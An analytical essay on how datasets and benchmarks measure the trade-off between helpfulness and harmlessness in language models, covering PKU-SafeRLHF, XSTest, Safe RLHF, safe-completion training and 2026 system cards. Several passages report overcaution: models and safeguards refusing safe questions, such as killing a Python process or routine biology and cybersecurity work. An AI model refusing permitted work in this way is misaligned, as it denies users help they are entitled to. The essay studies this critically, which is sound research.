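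*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preferences. The new safety labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. GPT-4 suggested a label for each item before a person decided, which should make the labels more consistent but also closer to GPT-4's suggestions. Workers on BeaverTails had been told to ignore accuracy when judging helpfulness, but the new guidelines put it first, followed by the amount of relevant information and how well the answer followed the request.

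In one published example, a user facing a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer describes paying through an intermediary. The other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests asking a lawyer about ways to settle. The second answer ranked higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the other case, a user wants to hack into a government database, and both answers recommend fraudulent emails. Both are unsafe at the highest severity level. Here the labels conflict, with one answer marked more helpful and the other less harmful.

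Two chosen cases can't establish a rate, but they show that workers can rate a safe answer as more helpful than an unsafe one, even when told to set safety aside. They also show that the labels can conflict when neither answer is acceptable. A developer would not want to train an assistant to give either hacking answer, so a conflict between them matters less than one between a plan and a refusal, but the conflict rate counts both equally.

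It also counts conflicts between two refusals. In an example from Vu and colleagues, a user asks for help with a phishing website. One answer only refuses, while the other refuses but offers legitimate guidance. Their reward models scored the answer with guidance 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. In another example, about a senator's home address, the answer that disclosed the address scored 10.1 points higher on helpfulness and 45.4 points lower on harmlessness. Both examples count as one conflict each, although only the second involves giving out something harmful.

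BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF label every answer as safe or unsafe, so a researcher could calculate separate conflict rates for pairs with two safe answers, two unsafe answers or one of each. Those rates would depend on who decides what is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model labeled 82% of the chosen answers unsafe. By the dataset's own labels, roughly half of all answers are safe. If the chosen answer is the safer of the two, it should be unsafe only when both are, which can be true of at most about half of typical pairs. Either GPT-4o-mini applied a much stricter standard than the dataset's labels or these pairs were unusual.

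Both datasets define unsafe responses fairly broadly. One example of an unsafe response in the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines is a list of swear words given to a user who asked for it. BeaverTails treats strong opinions on political topics as unsafe. Every such rule adds conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the user wanted the swear words or the opinion.

### The effect of the prompt mix

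Labeling each answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness controls for everything except how the prompts differ from those in ordinary use. BeaverTails consists largely of red-team questions. PKU-SafeRLHF is even further from ordinary use, because language models wrote 78% of its prompts after being instructed to produce harmful questions and given examples for each category of harm. We should expect a high conflict rate on such prompts.

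Suppose, as an invented example, that the labels conflict on 60% of pairs for red-team prompts and on 5% for all other prompts, and that red-team prompts make up 2% of use. The overall conflict rate is then

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 1.2% + 4.9% = 6.1%.

A dataset of only red-team prompts would show 60%, about ten times as much. Both figures would be correct, but the lower one describes what the assistant's users would encounter.

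In this example, four-fifths of the conflicts come from the other prompts because there are so many of them. If the rate on those prompts were 1% instead of 5%, the overall rate would fall to about 2%, and if it were 10%, the overall rate would rise to 11%. Lowering the rate on red-team prompts from 60% to 50% would reduce the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points. BeaverTails measures the rate on red-team prompts, which hardly affects the overall rate, and the 5% for the other prompts is a guess.

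The total number of conflicts isn't the only useful measure, since a developer may care more about rare requests for weapons than about a thousand small conflicts over tone. But measuring how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in ordinary users' requests requires both labels on ordinary prompts.

*Safe RLHF* comes closest to providing them. Dai and colleagues also collected preferences on some prompts unrelated to safety, so a researcher could calculate a conflict rate for those too. That rate would still need a noise baseline.

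Training on double-labeled data doesn't guarantee matched tests either. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains its models on PKU-SafeRLHF, then tests harmlessness on 900 prompts and helpfulness on another 900. Each set has 300 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, but the rest of the harmlessness set comes from collections of harmful or toxic prompts, and the rest of the helpfulness set comes from collections about truthfulness and general instructions. So two-thirds of the test prompts have the same mismatch as Anthropic's 2022 data.

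### Does telling labelers to ignore safety create the conflict?

Anthropic's workers were supposed to count a polite refusal of a highly inappropriate request as helpful, while the Peking workers were supposed to count a detailed crime plan as helpful. At least some of the 53.83% therefore depends on the instructions the workers were given.

Dai and colleagues wrote guides with examples because they thought workers might have trouble understanding the "artificially decoupled preference dimensions" of helpfulness and harmlessness. The later guidelines also told workers that safety "often conflicts" with the other qualities when a request is unsafe. A worker who has read that may look for a conflict in a doubtful case.

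*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the approach to models that handle images, separates helpfulness from harmlessness even further. Its instructions exclude ethics and safety entirely from the helpfulness score and give a bare refusal a score of 0. These rules almost guarantee a conflict whenever a bare refusal is compared with a detailed harmful answer.

On the other hand, if we want to know how much help the user loses when an assistant is harmless, we need to judge how well an answer serves the burglar's wish. I think the Peking instruction is better for measuring conflict, but it poorly describes what most people mean when they call an assistant helpful.

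The single-preference part of PKU-SafeRLHF, in which workers weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together and chose one answer, offers a partial check. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. The refusal is preferred under the single label, while the separate labels mark the compliant answer as more helpful and the refusal as safer. People who choose freely may therefore never express the preference for the poison recipe that appears when workers judge helpfulness separately.

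The conflict may still have been present. A worker who chose the refusal after weighing both qualities may have noticed that the other answer was more useful to the poisoner and decided that this shouldn't count. The agreement figures in *Safe RLHF* suggest that such weighing is hard. Workers agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69% for helpfulness alone and 67% for safety alone. The share of labels that researchers approved in quality checks also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. If the two qualities usually favored the same answer, combining them should not have made people less consistent. But the combined question is also vaguer, which could explain some of the drop.

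The missing comparison is a second helpfulness ranking, in which the same workers rank the same answers without being told to ignore safety. The difference between the two rankings would show how much the instruction adds to the conflict.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues used the double labels to train two models. The reward model scored helpfulness, and a "cost model" scored harm, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for safe ones. They then trained Alpaca-7B to

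maximize average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. A multiplier λ enforces it. The training minimizes −(average reward) + λ(average cost + d), and λ rises while the answers are too harmful and falls once they are safe enough. The assistant therefore gains little from becoming ever more cautious after it has met the limit. Anthropic's early assistants had no such limit, and they learned to recommend therapy to anyone who complained.

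The researchers repeated the process three times, with new answers and labels each time. From the second round on, red-teamers also added new attacks. The researchers then compared the final model, Beaver-v3, with the original Alpaca-7B using Elo scores.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

Based on the human scores, Beaver-v3 would be expected to beat Alpaca-7B 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. The first two rounds mostly made the answers safer, and the third made them more helpful while keeping most of them harmless.

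The labels conflicted on about half of the pairs in this kind of data, yet training improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. A label only compares two answers that Alpaca wrote, and a trained assistant can write a third that is better than either. Alpaca also started far from any point where improving one quality would require sacrificing the other, since it gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts and many of its answers were poor.

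The helpfulness gain is still surprising, because many of the test prompts were attacks and Beaver-v3 rarely complied with harmful requests. If the judges had considered only how well each answer did what the prompt asked, they should often have preferred Alpaca's compliant answers. Perhaps Alpaca's harmful answers were too weak to be much use, or perhaps the judges gave credit for safe alternatives, as the worker in the bribery case did.

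A trade-off did appear when the researchers replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight on harmlessness, testing seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable λ.

Separate labels seem to help, though no experiment here isolates their effect. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports how often trained models beat the models they started from:

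| Starting model | Single label: helpfulness / harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Even the single label improved both qualities. The separate labels did better throughout, but the researchers used them with the adjustable multiplier and used the single label with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from the training method. An earlier test in *BeaverTails* has the same problem. Safe RLHF beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness 86% of the time, while a model trained on Anthropic's data did so 65% of the time. A third model, trained on combined labels for the new answers with the same simpler method as the Anthropic one, also reached 65%. Using the same prompts and answers as Safe RLHF evidently wasn't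 enough to produce its gain.

Stronger starting models can also improve on both helpfulness and safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two ways of training an OpenAI model, one based on refusing and one that rewards as much help as safety allows. When human reviewers judged answers to safety-related prompts, the second model scored 0.90 for safety, compared with 0.87 for the first, and its helpfulness win rate was 0.53, compared with 0.30. A model trained mainly to refuse can evidently be improved on both measures.

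Some conflict remained when Li and colleagues tried to remove it by generating new answers. For BeaverTails pairs with conflicting labels, they had a model generate and revise a third answer intended to be more helpful and more harmless than both originals. On average, the reward models scored the new answers as much more harmless than either original, but 0.4 points less helpful than the answers that labelers had marked as more helpful.

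## Scoring helpfulness and safety on matched prompts

A developer can train an assistant on double-labeled pairs and still test its helpfulness on benign prompts and its safety on red-team prompts. Such a test has the same gaps as Anthropic's 2022 data.

An assistant with poor judgment can pass a test that scores helpfulness and safety on unrelated requests. Suppose an assistant refuses every request containing the word "kill" and answers everything else. If the test consists of 100 requests for recipes and 100 requests for ways to kill someone, the assistant answers every recipe request and refuses all the others, so it seems both helpful and safe, with no tradeoff between the two. It would also refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen program, but the test includes no such request.

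### Paired questions in XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 clearly safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions made by editing the safe ones as little as possible. Some unsafe questions are paired with two safe ones. In one pair, the safe question is about killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and the unsafe one is about killing a person. An assistant that judges questions by their vocabulary alone would fail this test.

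An assistant that reacts only to the word "kill" treats both questions alike, so it gets one of them right whether it answers or refuses. An assistant that works out what the user wants can get both right. Over many pairs, the word-based assistant refuses safe and unsafe questions equally often, which gives it a d′ of zero.

Röttger and colleagues tested the questions on models from 2023. They ran two of the models with and without a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message.

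| Model | Safe questions refused in full | Safe questions refused in part | Unsafe questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Without its system prompt, Llama 2 refused far fewer safe questions and still fully answered none of the 200 unsafe ones, though its partial answers to unsafe questions rose from one to five. Much of its caution therefore added almost no safety on this test. The Mistral model did face a trade-off, since the safety prompt nearly eliminated its harmful answers but raised full and partial refusals of safe questions from under 2% to almost 19%. GPT-4 did better than Mistral with the safety prompt on both kinds of question,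 so the size of the trade-off depends on how well a model can tell them apart.

Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words instead of the whole question. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during Llama 2's safety training. Anthropic's data has a similar imbalance, and the small models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on it also refused many of XSTest's safe questions.

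A few of the safe questions involve a more genuine conflict. A question about how to stage a massacre for a television show could come from a screenwriter or from someone using fiction as a cover. Röttger and colleagues think refusing such questions may be worth it, because otherwise anyone could get around the rules by mentioning a novel or a video game.

XSTest measures refusal rather than overall helpfulness. It counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate. This makes the responses easy to judge, and the annotators agreed on about 94% to 98% of them. However, a model could do well on the safe questions with useless answers.

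### A cost that standard benchmarks missed

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, show how much the choice of helpfulness test matters. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions and between 0 and 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they rephrased questions from Anthropic's red-team data as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write new responses, most of them refusals.

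Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much less harmful without meaningfully lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. With 500 examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, went from 77.2% to 77.1%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30% to 34%, a difference within the noise. With 2,000 examples, the two scores were 77.1% and 33%.

Over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples. The model trained on 2,000 of them responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest. A researcher who had run only the standard benchmarks would have concluded that safety training did not reduce helpfulness.

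Standard benchmarks contain very few prompts that a cautious assistant would refuse. Over-refusal appeared on harmless prompts that resemble red-team prompts, which were scarce in the training data as well as in the benchmarks. Bianchi and colleagues think this scarcity in the training data may have caused the over-refusal. If they are right, the loss of helpfulness is partly due to a defect in the data.

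Their safety measure was also flawed. They had trained a model to predict the 0-to-4 ratings that red-teamers gave their own attacks. It rated answers to ordinary instructions as harmful, apparently because its training data contained only red-team conversations. Someone who trusted those scores would have found a severe conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on harmless requests.

The researchers corrected the scorer by adding 2,000 ordinary exchanges from another dataset to its training data, all labeled harmless. The new scorer gave low harm scores to ordinary answers and still rated the safety-tuned models as safer. The added exchanges provide a small amount of the overlap that Anthropic's data lacked. The researchers assumed the exchanges were harmless instead of asking anyone to judge them, which is reasonable for everyday requests but wouldn't work for borderline ones.

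The grammatical form of a test prompt can change the result. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

XSTest keeps the wording of its prompts nearly the same and changes their aim. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the reverse case. Two prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to refuse requests with harmful intent, fully answered the first and refused the second. If responses are judged only by the information they give out, one of these must be wrong.

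OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, therefore judges the answer. It rewards an answer A to prompt x with

r(x, A) = h(x, A) · s(x, A),

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. For example, a full set of dangerous instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Meta's rule for Llama 2 ignored helpfulness on any prompt tagged as a safety prompt. Here helpfulness always counts, but it can't make up for a severe safety violation.

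An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by supporting the user's wider interests through explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. For example, advice on finding legal work helps a burglar in the second way, whether or not the burglar sees it as help.

To test the method, the researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained on safe-completions but differs from o3 in many other ways. Each model wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit activities. A language model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. A prompt counted as dual-use if its aim was unclear and a detailed answer could be misused. Automated graders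 judged every answer for safety and rated each safe answer for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Prompts | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Over 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

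Helpfulness and safety both improved or held steady on the same prompts, which is much better evidence than separate tests could give. However, one trade-off remained in the controlled pair, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious prompts about illicit activities, although its safe answers were more helpful. This makes sense, because an assistant that tries to offer something useful will sometimes offer too much. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor. GPT-5 Thinking showed no such loss of safety compared with o3, but it is also a more capable model.

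Some of the large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts may come from better refusals. The rubric gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2, and a partial answer or a suitable alternative 3, so a model can gain a point or two without giving the user any of the requested information. The sorting model also tended to classify dual-use prompts as malicious, so some of the gain may come from helping users with legitimate aims.

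The graders also left unsafe answers out of the helpfulness average. This makes sense for a developer who doesn't want credit for helping a criminal, but it can hide a loss to the user. Suppose a refusal-trained model gets 100 dual-use prompts. It gives 40 complete but unsafe answers, 20 bare refusals worth 1 point each, and 40 complete, safe answers worth 4 points each. Its 60 safe responses average 3.0. A safe-completion model instead gives partial answers worth 3 points to the first 40 prompts, safety advice worth 2 points to the next 20, and complete answers to the rest, for a higher average of 3.2. If the unsafe answers had counted as fully helpful, the refusal-trained model would have scored higher, with an average of 3.4.

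Human reviewers provide a partial check because they compared the helpfulness of both models' answers, including the unsafe ones. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful 56% of the time and o3 32%. They also preferred the safe-completion model in the controlled pair. The reviewers should have noticed if users had lost much useful information, but after rating two answers for safety, they may have been reluctant to call the dangerous one more helpful. The published win rates also combine all three kinds of prompt, so it's unclear from them whether the refusal-trained models were more helpful on some kinds.

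OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit behavior. The new policy allows broad overviews, such as common methods of car theft, that would have been grounds for refusal under the old one. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore come from the new policy instead of the training method. However, the human reviewers never saw the policy, and they rated the safe-completion models as slightly safer.

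A yes-or-no safety score can also miss how bad failures are, so two models that fail equally often may pose very different risks. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive.

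### Borderline prompts and the people who judge them

All these tests need someone to decide what counts as harmful, and people disagree most about prompts that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write versions of the same request at 11 levels of harm. It selected 150 prompts, almost two-thirds of them from the three middle levels, and had 100 people in the United States rate every prompt from 0 to 100.

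Ratings varied most on prompts with an intended harm level between 0.4 and 0.8. Part of this variation comes from the scale. Ratings can average close to 0 only if nearly everyone chooses a low number, while an average of 50 could mean that everyone chose 50 or that half chose 0 and half chose 100. The disagreement still matters, because a developer who collects labels from only one or two raters per prompt could easily get the opposite verdict from different raters.

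Harm ratings also varied with the rater. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues found that prompt features explained about 27% of the variation and rater traits only about 2%, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact.

Some of the disagreement may not reflect stable opinions. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, across seven pairs of similar PluriHarms prompts, a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points 36% of the time. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

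One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, so raters can be inconsistent even when the danger is obvious. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether raters are more inconsistent about borderline requests.

Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The less consistent raters may be too lenient, but a rater who gives nearly everything a high score has little room to be inconsistent.

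Disagreement of this kind makes a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness very hard to measure. Suppose that, on borderline prompts, two labelers with the same objective disagree on 45% of pairs instead of 37%. Under the earlier error model, labels for the two objectives would then differ on

0.45 + 0.10c

of the pairs, where c is the true conflict rate. The result would be 45% if the objectives never conflicted and 55% if they always did. With 1,000 double-labeled pairs, the margin of error on c would be about 31 points, compared with 12 points at the lower noise level.

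Disagreement between labelers may be less of a problem in practice, because PluriHarms measures disagreement about prompts, while labelers of training data compare answers. People who disagree about whether a question on self-harm research is harmful might still agree on the best answer to it. It would also help to have each labeler judge the same pair of answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, since stable differences between labelers would then no longer look like noise.

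We can learn little about borderline prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, because its helpful half probably has few of them and no pair is labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What developers report in 2026

The system cards and similar safety reports that developers usually publish with new models still tend to score different qualities on different prompts. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one section on requests that violate its policies and another on benign requests. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and, on benign requests, one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

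Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports over-refusal on benign prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, so the benign prompts cover some of the same subjects as the harmful ones. This makes them a better test of helpfulness than unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes. But a refusal rate doesn't measure how useful the model's answers were when it didn't refuse, and a harmless response rate doesn't distinguish a bare refusal from one that also offers help.

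Published rates are also hard to compare:

- *Claude Mythos Preview.* According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card, 97.84% of its responses to policy-violating requests were harmless, 1.4 points fewer than for Opus 4.6.
- *GPT-6 Astra.* OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure needs a matching set of legitimate security requests beside it.
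- *Gemini 3.7 Flash.* Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives only changes from the previous version. The model did 1.17 percentage points worse on text safety, with "low unjustified refusals". Without a starting level, a reader can't tell whether violations rose from 1% to about 2% or from 20% to about 21%.

Results for Claude Fable 5 vary widely depending on the prompts. Anthropic launched it with safeguards that pass some requests to a less capable model, and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions refused, and that the refusal rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

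These results can all be correct. If 4% of sessions involved biology or cybersecurity and the safeguards caught every one of them, the overall rate would be only 4%, but a biologist would find the assistant nearly useless for work. The over-refusal results in the June card are for other subjects, so they wouldn't show this problem.

The scoring rule also affects what a helpfulness score measures. Vals AI published one set of scores that gave Fable 5 credit for the other model's answers, which measures what a user gets from the whole product. It published another that counted every refusal as a failure, which measures how often Fable 5 itself helps.

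In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable at cybersecurity, so its safeguards would continue to block "some benign or borderline uses". These safeguards wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. A trade-off that shrinks when a classifier improves can't be entirely a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but users will still have some benign requests blocked until the classifier gets better.

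OpenAI reduces the problem by making GPT-6 Astra more cautious about dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two users can therefore get different answers to the same prompt, so a fair test would have to match account type as well as wording.

Developers could fill in much of what is missing at little expense. They already have answers to both harmful and benign prompts. They could grade all of these answers for both safety and helpfulness, as OpenAI did in its 2025 study, and include the unsafe ones in the helpfulness scores.
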